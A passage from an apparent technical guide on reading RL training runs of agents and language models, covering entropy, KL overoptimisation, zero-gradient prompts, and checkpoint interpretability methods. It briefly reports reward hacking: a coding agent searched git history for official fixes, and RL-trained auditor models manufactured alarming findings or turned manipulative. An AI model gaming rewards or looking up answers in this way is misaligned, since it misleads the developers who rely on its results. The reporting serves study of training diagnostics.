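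The idea was also tested on a real robot arm. The arm's policy was trained in simulation, then one joint was locked and training continued. Resetting $\sigma$ to its initial value gave an average score of 0.045 on 50 target positions, compared with about −0.01 without a reset.

Grieco and colleagues conclude that $\sigma$ fully explains the success of the established remedies. The matched run is strong evidence for that one benchmark, but the claim is broader than the experiments support. Policies with discrete actions have no $\sigma$, and Moalla and colleagues' collapsed Atari agents had high entropy, the opposite of a shrinking spread. Shrinking the learning rate along with $\sigma^2$ prevented the collapse but left rewards slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the successful methods.

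A developer who suspects that lost plasticity is causing a plateau should measure it directly, by training a copy of the current checkpoint and a fresh network of the same design on the same new target for the same number of updates. If the copy ends with a much larger error than the fresh network, the flat return may be due to the agent's network, and extending the run unchanged is a poor test of whether a higher return is possible.

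## Reading a training run of a language model

RL runs on language models produce the same entropy, KL and gradient curves as other policy-gradient runs. They also produce curves that exist only because the model writes text: the length of its answers, the number of turns an agent takes, and the share of answers that hit the length limit. When the reward goes flat, the training prompts may have stopped producing a gradient, which a developer can check by counting the prompts that still produce one.

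### Prompts that produce no gradient

If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$ and writes 8 independent answers, the chance that all of them earn the same reward, which makes every GRPO advantage zero, is

$$p^8 + (1-p)^8.$$

If a model samples eight answers per prompt and each is correct with probability $p$, the share of groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong is 0.8% at $p = 0.5$, 43% at $p = 0.9$ and 66% at $p = 0.95$. These groups cannot change the model. As the model masters its prompts, they take up most of the computing time, and the learning curve flattens while one answer in twenty is still wrong.

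The average reward doesn't show how many groups are informative. An average of 50% could mean that the model solves every prompt half the time, in which case almost every group is informative, or that it always solves half the prompts and never solves the rest, in which case no group is. Real prompts can be close to the second case. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to fix reported bugs in code repositories. They had other models attempt each training issue 3 to 12 times and found that the models solved most issues either every time or never. They kept only the issues with mixed results.

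It helps to log the share of zero-advantage groups, counting all-correct and all-wrong groups separately. If too many groups are all correct, the prompts need to be harder. If too many are all wrong, sampling more answers per prompt may be enough. At a success rate of 1%, 92% of groups of 8 contain no correct answer, compared with 53% of groups of 64.

Many recipes discard the uninformative groups. If the log covers only the remaining groups, the reward curve shifts just as it does when easy prompts are dropped. At a success rate of $p = 0.95$, the average success rate in the remaining groups of 8 is about 85%.

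A lack of reward differences can also prevent a model from recovering after its performance collapses. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, describe a run in which a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the maths benchmark MATH500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Its answers grew until they hit the token limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Because nearly every answer now failed, the model had no reward differences to learn from in most updates, and its accuracy stayed near zero.

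### Answer length and cut-off answers

Longer answers may contain more checking and better reasoning, but the original version of GRPO can also lengthen them because it divides each answer's contribution by the number of tokens in the answer. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 gets a penalty of 0.00058 per token if it has 1,000 tokens, and a tenth of that if it has 10,000. Training therefore discourages each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. Song and colleagues divided by a fixed constant instead.

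Answers that reach the length limit need their own curve, because they usually score zero whatever they contain. Early in one RL run of a coding agent, about 20% of attempts ran out of tokens or turns before the agent submitted anything. Tests of the unfinished code showed that 24.3% of these attempts had fixed the bug. The reward therefore understated the success rate by about 5 percentage points, and training penalised correct work. The agent had often kept writing and rerunning tests instead of submitting. Average reward declined, and training eventually collapsed.

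The remedy was to submit the code automatically at the limit and give half the normal reward if it passed. An earlier project, DeepSWE, had recommended leaving cut-off attempts out of the update. When Song and colleagues tried that, the reward fell steadily until training collapsed. They attribute the different result to their starting model, which had already been fine-tuned extensively on long tasks, and to their harder data.

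### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Large runs usually generate answers with a fast inference engine and compute gradients with a separate trainer. Even with identical weights, the two programs give slightly different probabilities for the same token because they round numbers differently and perform operations in a different order. The policy gradient assumes that the answers come from the policy being updated, so this mismatch makes the data slightly off-policy.

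Small differences between the two programs' log-probabilities add up over a long answer. If the log-probabilities differ by 0.001 per token, always in the same direction, the total difference after 10,000 tokens is 10, so the probabilities of the whole answer differ by a factor of about 22,000. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 per token partly cancel, and typically leave a factor of about 2.7.

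The usual PPO diagnostics may not show a mismatch between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities. In many implementations, the trainer recomputes the old probabilities before the first update, so the ratio $\rho$ starts at exactly 1 and the approximate KL at 0, however large the mismatch. To check for it directly, the developer can compute the sampled tokens' log-probabilities in both the sampler and the trainer before any update, and record the mean and largest difference. If the gap grows while the reward stalls, the developer can resume from an earlier checkpoint with higher numerical precision. If the reward then keeps rising, that suggests the stall came from an engineering fault rather than a limit on what the model can learn. In runs where sampling and training overlap, the sampler may also be using weights that are several updates old, which also makes its probabilities differ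 from the trainer's.

### Entropy and reward

For a language model, the logged entropy is an average over tokens. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracked it in 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on maths and coding problems without an entropy bonus or KL penalty. In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero, a pattern called entropy collapse, while accuracy on validation problems rose and then levelled off. On average over runs of 2,400 gradient steps, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 steps, and more than 90% of each came in the first 800.

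Validation accuracy $R$ and entropy $H$ followed a simple curve,

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. With illustrative values of $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$, accuracy is 44% at an entropy of 0.6, 53% at 0.3 and 60% at 0. Entropy cannot go below zero, so $b - a$, here 60%, is the predicted ceiling. Two constants were enough to fit more than 200 data points. An online summary of *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adds that a fit to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an error of about 1%, and that the constants were the same for the three RL algorithms in the comparison.

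Cui and colleagues also explain why entropy falls. For a small change $\Delta z$ in the logits, the entropy of the next token changes by approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\text{Cov}\big(\ln \pi,\ \Delta z\big),$$

and in a simplified policy gradient $\Delta z$ is proportional to the advantage. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and only the likelier one leads to a correct answer. The advantages are 0.1 and −0.9 and the covariance is about 0.2, so a step of size 0.1 lowers the entropy by 0.02. If only the rarer token is correct, the signs reverse and the entropy rises by the same amount. A pretrained model's favourite tokens are mostly good ones, so the covariance stayed mostly positive and entropy kept falling.

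The ceiling applies to training that does not control entropy. Cui's group developed two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, that restrict updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. According to verl's *Recipe*, a manual page for running them, the methods beat GRPO by 2.0% on average with a 7-billion-parameter model and by 6.4% with a 32-billion-parameter model.

Entropy is a much more doubtful guide to accuracy across different recipes. Yu and colleagues trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six RL objectives each, and the runs' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. One objective, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet its models solved 61% and 71% of MATH500. Clip-Cov had one of the lowest final entropies among the 3-billion-parameter models and the highest average accuracy over five benchmarks. Each combination of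 model and objective had only one seed, and training changed only small add-on matrices (LoRA), so the exact rankings may not hold up. The covariance formula, however, correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between neighbouring checkpoints 95.5% of the time, excluding the failed run.

One reason for the poor ranking is that the average mixes successful and failed answers. With success rate $p$,

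$$H = p\,H_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,H_{\text{failure}}.$$

Yu and colleagues generally found higher entropy in failed answers than in successful ones. Suppose the average is 0.5 in failed answers and 0.2 in successful ones. If the success rate rises from 40% to 70% and nothing else changes, the overall average falls from 0.38 to 0.29. Entropy falls because the model succeeds more often, while its correct answers remain as varied as before. A smooth curve between entropy and accuracy therefore doesn't establish that a model gains accuracy by losing entropy.

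Entropy can change even when there is nothing to learn. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, when training on random rewards under certain conditions, PPO's lower clipping limit raises entropy and its upper limit lowers it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that some projects improved performance by preventing entropy collapse and others by deliberately minimising entropy. A falling entropy curve therefore doesn't measure progress, but it is a reason to check how varied the correct answers still are.

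### KL and the overoptimised reward model

The KL divergence to the starting model measures how far training has moved the policy overall. For a whole answer, it is the sum of the per-token divergences, so an average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. Some logs show this sum, and others show the average per token.

KL matters most when the reward comes from a model of human preferences, because such a reward becomes less reliable the further the policy moves from the answers the reward model was fitted on. The classic measurements are by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the purpose, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for the raters. Its judgements served as training data for smaller proxy models, and PPO then trained a language model to score highly on a proxy. The proxy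 score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gain in gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

Setting the derivative $\alpha - \beta\ln d - \beta$ to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the peak is at $d^* = 4.5$, or a KL of 20 nats, and the gain there is 1.8. The gain falls to 1.4 at 60 nats and to zero at 148 nats, although the proxy score may still be rising. The formula fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope.

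In these experiments, $\alpha$ was about the same for proxies of every size and $\beta$ changed smoothly with size, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for a new proxy. More comparison data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty only made the policy stop earlier, without improving the gold score at a given KL, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

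A KL that is safe for one method may not be safe for another. Choosing the best of $n$ answers has a KL of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is only 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers, and RL needed far more KL for the same improvement. KL also rises when the policy changes in ways unrelated to the reward, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a lot at a low KL.

The same pattern later appeared in methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula fitted these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the rise and fall in win rate is better established than the formula's logarithmic term.

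Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given amount of preference data can take a policy. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the allowed KL. Once $K$ exceeds about $\ln M$, moving further from the starting model gains nothing and risks overoptimisation. More data helps slowly: going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles $\ln M$ and raises the achievable gain by about 41%. Experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion fitted the law well ($R^2$ of 97% to 99%). They used best-of-$n$ selection and a direct reweighting of answers, however, and not RL runs. Since RL spends KL less efficiently, $\ln M$ is not a ready-made KL limit for PPO.

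A real run has no gold model, so the developer needs fresh human ratings of answers from several checkpoints and should use those ratings to choose a checkpoint. With checkable rewards, held-out tasks serve the same purpose. If training reward rises while held-out accuracy falls, as in the run Verma describes, the extra reward is no reason to keep the later checkpoint.

### One dominant direction in the weights

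The weights themselves can change in a surprisingly simple way during RL. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, subtracted the starting weights from the trained ones and applied a singular value decomposition to the difference $\Delta W$ in each weight matrix:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each term detects one pattern $v_i$ in the input and adds a multiple of one pattern $u_i$ to the matrix's output. The group kept only the largest term, scaled it up to the size of the whole change, and added it to the starting model. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this replaces almost 17 million numbers with about 8,000.

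On average, the resulting models were 99.17% as accurate as the fully trained ones. The tests covered PPO, GRPO and several other RL algorithms, mostly on maths problems and with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter model that learned a simplified form of poker by playing against itself won 65% of its games after full training and 62% with only the leading terms.

The result is narrower than "one direction recovers over 99% of the gains" in three ways. First, the 99.17% is a share of the trained model's accuracy, not of the gain. If training raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, a copy with 99.17% of the final accuracy has about 97% of the gain. Second, each weight matrix has its own direction, and a large model has hundreds of these matrices. Third, in the run for which the paper breaks down the update, the leading term made up only 19.3% of the update's size, so the scaling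 enlarged it about fivefold. With supervised fine-tuning, the leading terms alone kept just 2.5% of the trained model's accuracy on MATH-500. The scaling may partly explain this difference, because there the update was much bigger and the scaling was about thirteenfold.

To test whether the direction $u_1$ moves predictably, Cai and colleagues fitted a straight-line relation between its position at successive checkpoints and the model's accuracy. The average $R^2$ was 0.914. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because $u_1$ has thousands of coordinates, far more than the number of checkpoints, so some combination of them will fit almost any steadily rising curve.

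Forecasting later checkpoints is a harder test. The group extended the fitted line to predict the final update and measured the accuracy of the predicted model. For one 8-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the average scores on six benchmarks were:

| Share of training used | Score at that point | Score of the predicted model | Score after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
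| 10% | 40.55 | 46.47 | 53.38 |
| 40% | 46.30 | 53.31 | 53.38 |

When made 10% of the way through training, the forecast recovered less than half of the remaining gain. At 40%, it recovered nearly all of it, though with plain GRPO it stopped about 2 points short. The method also seems to need the final accuracy as an input, since it solves for the update at which the model would match the fully trained one. "Fully trained" is a loose standard, because runs ended when the average reward had not improved for five consecutive steps, which can happen by chance on a noisy curve.

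The forecast gives the weights and their likely accuracy, but it does not identify which inputs contain the pattern $v_1$ or how adding $u_1$ changes the model's reasoning. If a model were learning to choose option A regardless of the question, as the models of Mishra and colleagues did, its weights might move just as smoothly along a dominant direction. Extrapolating them would predict a high training reward without revealing the shortcut. Cai and colleagues say that their findings lack a theoretical foundation, and they leave causal tracing inside the network to future work.

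The text of the answers did contain one clue. When the base model was run on the trained model's answers token by token, its predictions differed mainly at opening words such as "Alright" and turning points such as "Wait". Given only the first 20 tokens of an answer by the model with the leading terms, the base model came close to the accuracy of the fully trained model. The base model apparently had much of the ability already, and RL made it start its answers in a way that used that ability.

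### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether this holds for RL in general. Much of the argument turns on pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. For a problem with success rate $p$ it is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate, while pass@k for large $k$ shows how many problems the model can solve at all. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves every problem 10% of the time, and after RL it solves 80% of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the rest. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 72%, but pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 80%.

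According to Yu and colleagues' summary, Yue and colleagues (2025) concluded that RL on checkable answers mainly makes models better at finding solutions they could already reach, and can reduce the number of problems they solve at large $k$. *Poly-EPO* (2026) cites a paper with the opposing claim, in its title, that prolonged RL expands the boundaries of reasoning.

Newer measurements partly support the sharpening view. Among the 7-billion-parameter models that Yu and colleagues trained, the DAPO model had the highest MATH500 accuracy when each model gave its single most probable answer (77.2%), but models trained with two other objectives had higher pass@64 (94.8% and 94.0%, against 92.6%). They also sorted correct solutions by strategy and computed an effective number of strategies, the exponential of the entropy of the strategy shares. Three equally common strategies count as 3, while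 shares of 90%, 5% and 5% count as about 1.5. This number was lower after RL than before in every trained model with enough data. Their analysis of its link to pass@k was only exploratory.

In *SWE-Master*, RL raised the share of issues solved on the first attempt from 57.8% to 61.4%, a gain of 18 issues on a benchmark of 500. When a separate model picked the best of eight attempts, RL raised the share only from 70.2% to 70.8%, a gain of 3 issues. This smaller gain fits the sharpening view, but the best-of-eight scores also depend on how well the separate model chose. After RL, at least one of the eight attempts was correct for 76.2% of issues, so the separate model did not always pick a correct attempt when there was one.

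Pass@k alone cannot settle the dispute over whether RL teaches new abilities, because a softmax policy gives every possible answer some probability. If RL raises a problem's success rate from 0.01% to 50%, the base model's pass@256 was only 2.5%, so the ability would look new even though the base model already had it at a very low rate. Lucky guesses can make the base model appear to have an ability it lacks. On a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, random guessing solves 64% of problems at $k = 1{,}024$. Checking the reasoning as well as the final answer removes most lucky guesses.

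GRPO is biased towards abilities that the model already shows occasionally, because a prompt the model never solves yields only zero-advantage groups. Training on other prompts can still raise the success rate on such a prompt above zero, and the prompt then starts to contribute to learning. A run that raises pass@1 but not pass@k is still useful to anyone who needs a correct answer on the first try, but the resulting model is a worse starting point for further RL, which needs occasional successes on hard problems.

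### A healthy run, judged by reward, turns and entropy

Song and colleagues conclude from three curves that their final training run was stable and effective. The reward rose from 0.35 and levelled off, the number of turns per attempt increased gradually, and entropy declined steadily without collapsing. The curves rule out the collapse the team had seen with other ways of handling cut-off attempts, and the better benchmark score confirms that the agent improved at fixing bugs.

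The curves are less informative about how the agent improved. The reward gives half credit for a fix submitted automatically at the limit, so an average of 0.45 could mean that the agent solves 45% of issues and submits every fix itself, or that it solves 60% and half of those fixes are submitted automatically.

The rise in turns is also ambiguous. Song and colleagues suggest that the agent explores more and checks its work more thoroughly, and it did run commands and edit files more often after RL. But needless rounds of testing had also caused the cut-offs early in training, and with the half reward, the agent loses less reward by lingering than it did before. On the benchmark, the trained agent most often used 120 to 140 of its 150 turns. A developer could separate useful checking from delay by saving the code after every turn and finding the first version that passes the hidden tests.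 If the agent typically has a working fix by turn 60 and submits at turn 130, most of the later turns are wasted.

None of the three curves would show an agent trying to look up the answer. The group found this behaviour in the commands the agent typed. In some attempts, it used `git log` and `git show` to search for the official fix, so the environment blocked both commands throughout training. When the group allowed them in an evaluation, it identified such lookups in 51 samples before RL and 28 after. The lookups did not inflate the results, since the trained agent solved 58.4% of issues with the commands available and 61.4% without them.

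## Comparing behaviour and representations across checkpoints

The coding agent's training curves averaged over whatever it happened to do. Saved checkpoints allow a more direct comparison, because a developer can put two of them in the same situation and see what each one does. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a set of situations and keep it fixed.
2. Run every checkpoint on the set and record its actions.
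3. Describe each checkpoint's behaviour in readable terms, such as rules or named strategies.
4. Look inside the networks for changes that accompany the change in behaviour.
5. Change the situation or the network and check whether the behaviour changes as the description predicts.

Few published studies take all five steps, and the last is often missing.

### Replaying checkpoints on fixed situations

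Unless two checkpoints are compared on the same fixed set of frames, a change in where the agent goes can look like a change in how it acts. Suppose the agent jumps in 90% of frames with an enemy nearby and 10% of other frames at both checkpoints. If the later checkpoint gets further into the level and meets enemies in 50% of its frames instead of 20%, the agent's overall jump rate rises from 26% to 50%, although it acts the same way in each kind of frame.

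The set can consist of single states or of starting points. With single states, the developer feeds the same observation to each checkpoint and compares the action probabilities. A simple measure is the total variation distance,

$$\tfrac12\sum_a |\pi_1(a|s) - \pi_2(a|s)|.$$

If the probabilities of three actions in a given state change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at one checkpoint to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 at another, the total variation distance is 0.3, meaning that 30% of the probability has moved to another action. Running both checkpoints from the same starting points shows longer patterns of behaviour, but the rollouts visit different states as soon as the checkpoints act differently. The states used for comparison should also include situations that never occurred in training, such as a coin moved from its usual place.

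*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) tests checkpoints of AlphaZero on standard chess openings. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its network gives each move a probability and predicts the result of the game, and a tree search uses both. For the first 25,000 of a million training steps, the network gave every opening move roughly the same probability. Over the next 30,000 or so, it came to favour the two standard pawn moves, 1. d4 and 1. e4.

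Replay also separated runs that had settled on different moves. After the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four seeds gave the reply 3...a6 probabilities of 89% and 86%, while the other two gave 3...Nf6 93% and 89%. In chess theory, the two replies are about equal, so this is a full-scale version of the earlier two-action example.

Experts can provide the description in step 3. McGrath's group had checkpoints play each other and gave Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and co-author, 100 randomly chosen games from each pairing before he saw any measurements. He judged that the checkpoint from training step 16,000 valued pieces incorrectly, that the one from step 32,000 had mostly learned their values, and that later checkpoints improved mainly in king safety.

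Kramnik also thought tactical skill came before positional skill, so the group played a further 1,000 games from tactical openings and 1,000 from positional ones for each pair of checkpoints. Between steps 32,000 and 64,000, the program gained 365 rating points in tactical openings and 343 in positional ones. Between steps 64,000 and 128,000, it gained 152 and 123. If positional skill had been catching up, the program should have gained more in positional openings over this later interval. The games therefore provide little evidence for his hypothesis, at least up to step 128,000.

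### Fitting logical rules to rollouts

A program can also write the description. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) use a method that searches for the shortest set of if-then rules that fits a collection of examples. They first choose features a person would understand, such as "a requested shelf lies to the north at distance 1". Each recorded step then becomes an example listing the features present, the action the agent took and the actions it did not take. They repeat the search for checkpoints throughout training and compare the resulting rules.

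Their main test was a simulated warehouse called RWARE, where two agents fetch requested shelves from a grid of 11 by 10 cells. One rule from the end of training tells an agent to move forward if it carries nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north. To measure how much of the behaviour such rules capture, the group computes an activation rate for each action:

$$\alpha(a) = \frac{\text{steps where the agent took } a \text{ and the rules imply } a}{\text{steps where the agent took } a}$$

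Two further measures compare the rules from different checkpoints. The semantic distance looks at the sets of actions, $A_1$ and $A_2$, that two rule sets imply in the same state:

$$\delta = 1 - \frac{|A_1 \cap A_2|}{|A_1 \cup A_2|}$$

If one rule set implies "forward" and the other implies "forward" and "left", the semantic distance is 0.5. The syntactic distance applies the same formula to the written conditions of the rules. Changing "at most one cell" to "at most two cells" produces a different condition, so the syntactic distance can be large even when the rules agree in almost every state. The semantic distance is therefore the better guide to behaviour.

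The return curve does not show how agents' rules change during training or differ from one another. In the warehouse, the activation rate of the whole rule set rose from about 8% to almost 30% and levelled off before the return did. Most of the growth came from the action of loading a shelf. The rates for movements barely changed, which Veronese and colleagues attribute to movements being able to replace one another (three left turns equal one right turn). By contrast, in Simple Adversary, a game in which two defenders try to keep an opponent away from a target, the distances between the agents' rules kept changing after the return had converged. The two defenders' rules also differed from each other nearly as much as they differed from the opponent's, probably because each defender covered a different landmark.

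The early settling in the warehouse is weaker evidence than the later changes in Simple Adversary. Rules that match at most 30% of the actions do not describe the rest, where the policy may have kept changing while the return rose. The activation rate also does not count false alarms, where a rule recommends an action the agent does not take, so a rule that recommended loading in every state would score 100% for that action. The fitting step discourages such rules because the examples list the actions the agent rejected, but a careful reader would also count the false alarms.

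Rules that change between checkpoints can be misleading too, since two batches of rollouts from the same checkpoint may yield different rules. Fitting rules separately to two batches from one checkpoint measures this noise, which can then be compared with the difference between checkpoints.

Veronese and colleagues altered the rules to see which features mattered. The activation rate fell most when they scrambled what the agent carries or where the requested shelves are. This shows which conditions the rules depend on, but finding out what the agent relies on would require changing what it observes and watching its actions.

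### Grouping transcripts by strategy

Language-model transcripts are too varied for a short list of hand-written features to capture, so researchers have a second model describe them. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, published by Anthropic, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 as an auditor that questions another model to discover behaviour planted in its instructions. They analysed 81,000 evaluation transcripts from five training configurations. A small model summarised the strategy in each transcript in one paragraph, and software turned the summaries into vectors and clustered them. Each cluster was labelled by what set it apart from the others, and the clusters were then merged into 14 strategy types in five broad categories.

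The best configuration reached an audit quality of 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. The auditor's mix of strategies shows how it did this, which the score does not. The auditor increasingly ran controlled experiments, varying the framing of a question and comparing the replies, rather than pressing the other model for a confession.

The mix was just as informative about two failed configurations. One rewarded the auditor for how concerning its findings were, the other for a correct verdict on the planted behaviour. Both auditors learned to exploit their rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions they had not established. But the auditor rewarded for correct verdicts became aggressive and manipulative, while the one rewarded for concerning findings drifted into pressured confessions and outright failures. A developer who saw only the rewards would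 not know that the two runs had failed differently.

Strategy counts also help explain a rising score. Suppose audits based on experiments score 80 on average and audits based on pressing for confessions score 50. If the share of audits based on experiments rises from 20% to 70%, the average rises from 56 to 71, even though the auditor has become no better at either strategy. Any rise beyond 71 would come from improvement within the strategies.

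Clustering can only find tactics that appear in the summaries, and a summariser may miss a tactic that nobody has described before, so people should label a sample of transcripts by hand. The clusters also don't establish that running experiments causes better audits. A developer could test that by instructing the untrained model to run controlled experiments and scoring its audits.

### Dating concepts with linear probes

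Inside a network, the simplest tool is a linear probe, a small regression model that tries to read a concept from the network's activations. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function of the chess position, such as whether the player can capture the opponent's queen. For the activations $z$ of one layer at one checkpoint, the probe predicts the concept's value as

$$\hat c = w^\top z + b.$$

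Each layer has 16,384 activations. A penalty pushes most of the weights $w$ to zero, which makes it harder for the probe to compute the concept itself. The group fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games. They tested numerical concepts on another 30,000 and scored them by $r^2$, the share of the variance the probe explains. For yes-or-no concepts they used twice the accuracy minus one, so 80% accuracy on balanced data gives 0.6 and guessing gives 0.

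Every checkpoint was tested on positions from the same human games, so a change in a probe's score had to come from the network. Repeating the fit for all 20 layers and many checkpoints shows where and when each concept becomes readable. Many concepts began to rise around step 32,000, around when the opening moves changed. By step 64,000, a probe could predict the overall evaluation given by Stockfish, a conventional chess program, with an $r^2$ above 0.75. A second training run gave very similar results.

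Two controls make the dates more credible. The group fitted probes to the raw board, which shows how much of a concept is readable without any computation by the network, and fitted others to predict random numbers, which shows how well a probe can fit a meaningless target. They also found that some concepts, including threats, were most readable in early layers and much less so in later ones. Someone who probed only the last layer would have concluded that the network did not compute these concepts.

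A low probe score may mean that the network does not compute the concept, encodes it nonlinearly, or assesses it differently. In one case the errors were informative. Among the positions with the largest errors, the probe rated 12 as better for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish searches such exchanges separately, so its evaluation does not need to include them.

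A probe can detect a concept that the network does not use. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) tested encoding and use separately in a version of AlphaZero that plays the board game Hex. It used probes to check whether the activations encoded a concept, and constructed positions to check whether the program could win by using it. Performance on these positions improved about halfway through training. One of the concepts was the bridge, a pair of stones that the opponent cannot disconnect. The program learned to use bridges about 60% of the way through training, after information about them had built up in its activations, so a probe alone would have dated the skill too early.

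McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation, not causation, and explain why causation is hard to test in chess. For example, if a queen cannot move without exposing its king to check, nobody can free the queen without changing something else in the position. Editing the network's activations directly avoids this problem but may put the network into a state it never normally reaches.

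*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted new concepts from AlphaZero without human labels, partly by using the program's training history to select complex positions. It tested the concepts by trying to teach them to another AI agent, and kept only those the agent could learn. Successful teaching shows that a concept carries usable information, but not that AlphaZero relies on it when choosing a move.

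### Attribution from hidden layers on CoinRun

Attribution starts from an output and asks how much each hidden activation contributed to it. In 2020, researchers applied it to a PPO agent that had played CoinRun for about two billion steps. They used integrated gradients, which follow the output $F$ as the activations grow from zero to their actual values $a$:

$$\text{attribution}_i = a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

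The attributions add up to $F(a) - F(0)$. For $F = a_1a_2$ with $a = (2, 3)$, each activation gets 3, and the total is 6, the correct output. Multiplying each activation by its gradient at the end point would give 6 each, for a total of 12, which is twice the correct output.

The researchers computed attributions to the critic's value estimate and grouped them into a few recurring patterns with non-negative matrix factorisation. Several patterns in one middle layer corresponded to objects in the game, such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws. The patterns also explained some errors. For example, the estimated chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

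To test the labels, the researchers edited the network. If $v$ is the direction of the buzzsaw pattern, multiplying the activations by

$$P = I - \frac{vv^\top}{\|v\|^2}$$

removes that direction and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. They built this projection into the weights of the next layer and ran each version on 10,000 levels:

| Cause of failure | Original agent | Buzzsaw pattern removed | Pattern for left-moving enemies removed |
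|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Several or other | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

The damage was specific to the labelled object, with some spillover to right-moving enemies, perhaps because enemies can turn round. This is good evidence that the agent used the patterns to avoid these hazards, but it must also have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed because of them in 32.20% of levels, so the edit produced only about 39% of the effect of full blindness. The edits did not test whether the agent was pursuing the coin, which agents of this kind often run past when it moves.

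The same researchers proposed a diversity hypothesis: interpretable features tend to arise if, and only if, the training situations vary enough at the relevant level of abstraction. The features they could interpret in CoinRun responded to objects, whose layout varies between levels. They trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels, and two of the researchers rated how interpretable eight features of each agent were. The average rating rose from 20% with 100 levels to 84% with 100,000, while success on unseen levels rose from about 63% to 99%. But the ratings were subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features as interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers called the hypothesis highly unproven. If it is right, an agent's features will be hardest to interpret when its training was narrow, which is also when a flat return is least informative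 about how the agent will do in new situations.

### Saliency maps and attention metrics

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect an agent's output. Some methods compute it from gradients, while others blur or mask a small region and measure how the output changes. The maps are easy to make for every checkpoint, but they may not show what the agent attends to.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested interpretations of saliency maps by changing the state of the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a famous account holds that agents learn to dig a tunnel and aim the ball through it. The maps seemed to support this account because they highlighted the tunnel. When the researchers moved the whole brick pattern sideways, the tunnel remained but its saliency changed, and mirroring the scene did not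 mirror the map. The tunnel's saliency therefore depended partly on its location on the screen.

In Amidar, a maze game, the score display was often as salient as the player's own character. The group froze the score, made it count down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's rewards fell by different amounts, but the saliency of the display followed nearly the same course each time. The saliency map correctly showed that the display mattered, but not how much. A third interpretation, that nearby enemies are more salient because the agent is avoiding them, also failed, because moving enemies closer had almost no effect on their saliency.

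These experiments refute the inference from the saliency map, but the agent may still have learned to aim at tunnels. The direct test would be to move the tunnel and record where the agent sends the ball. Few researchers had run tests of this kind. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents' behaviour based on saliency maps in 11 papers, and only three of those claims came with further experimental evidence. They recommend using the maps to generate hypotheses.

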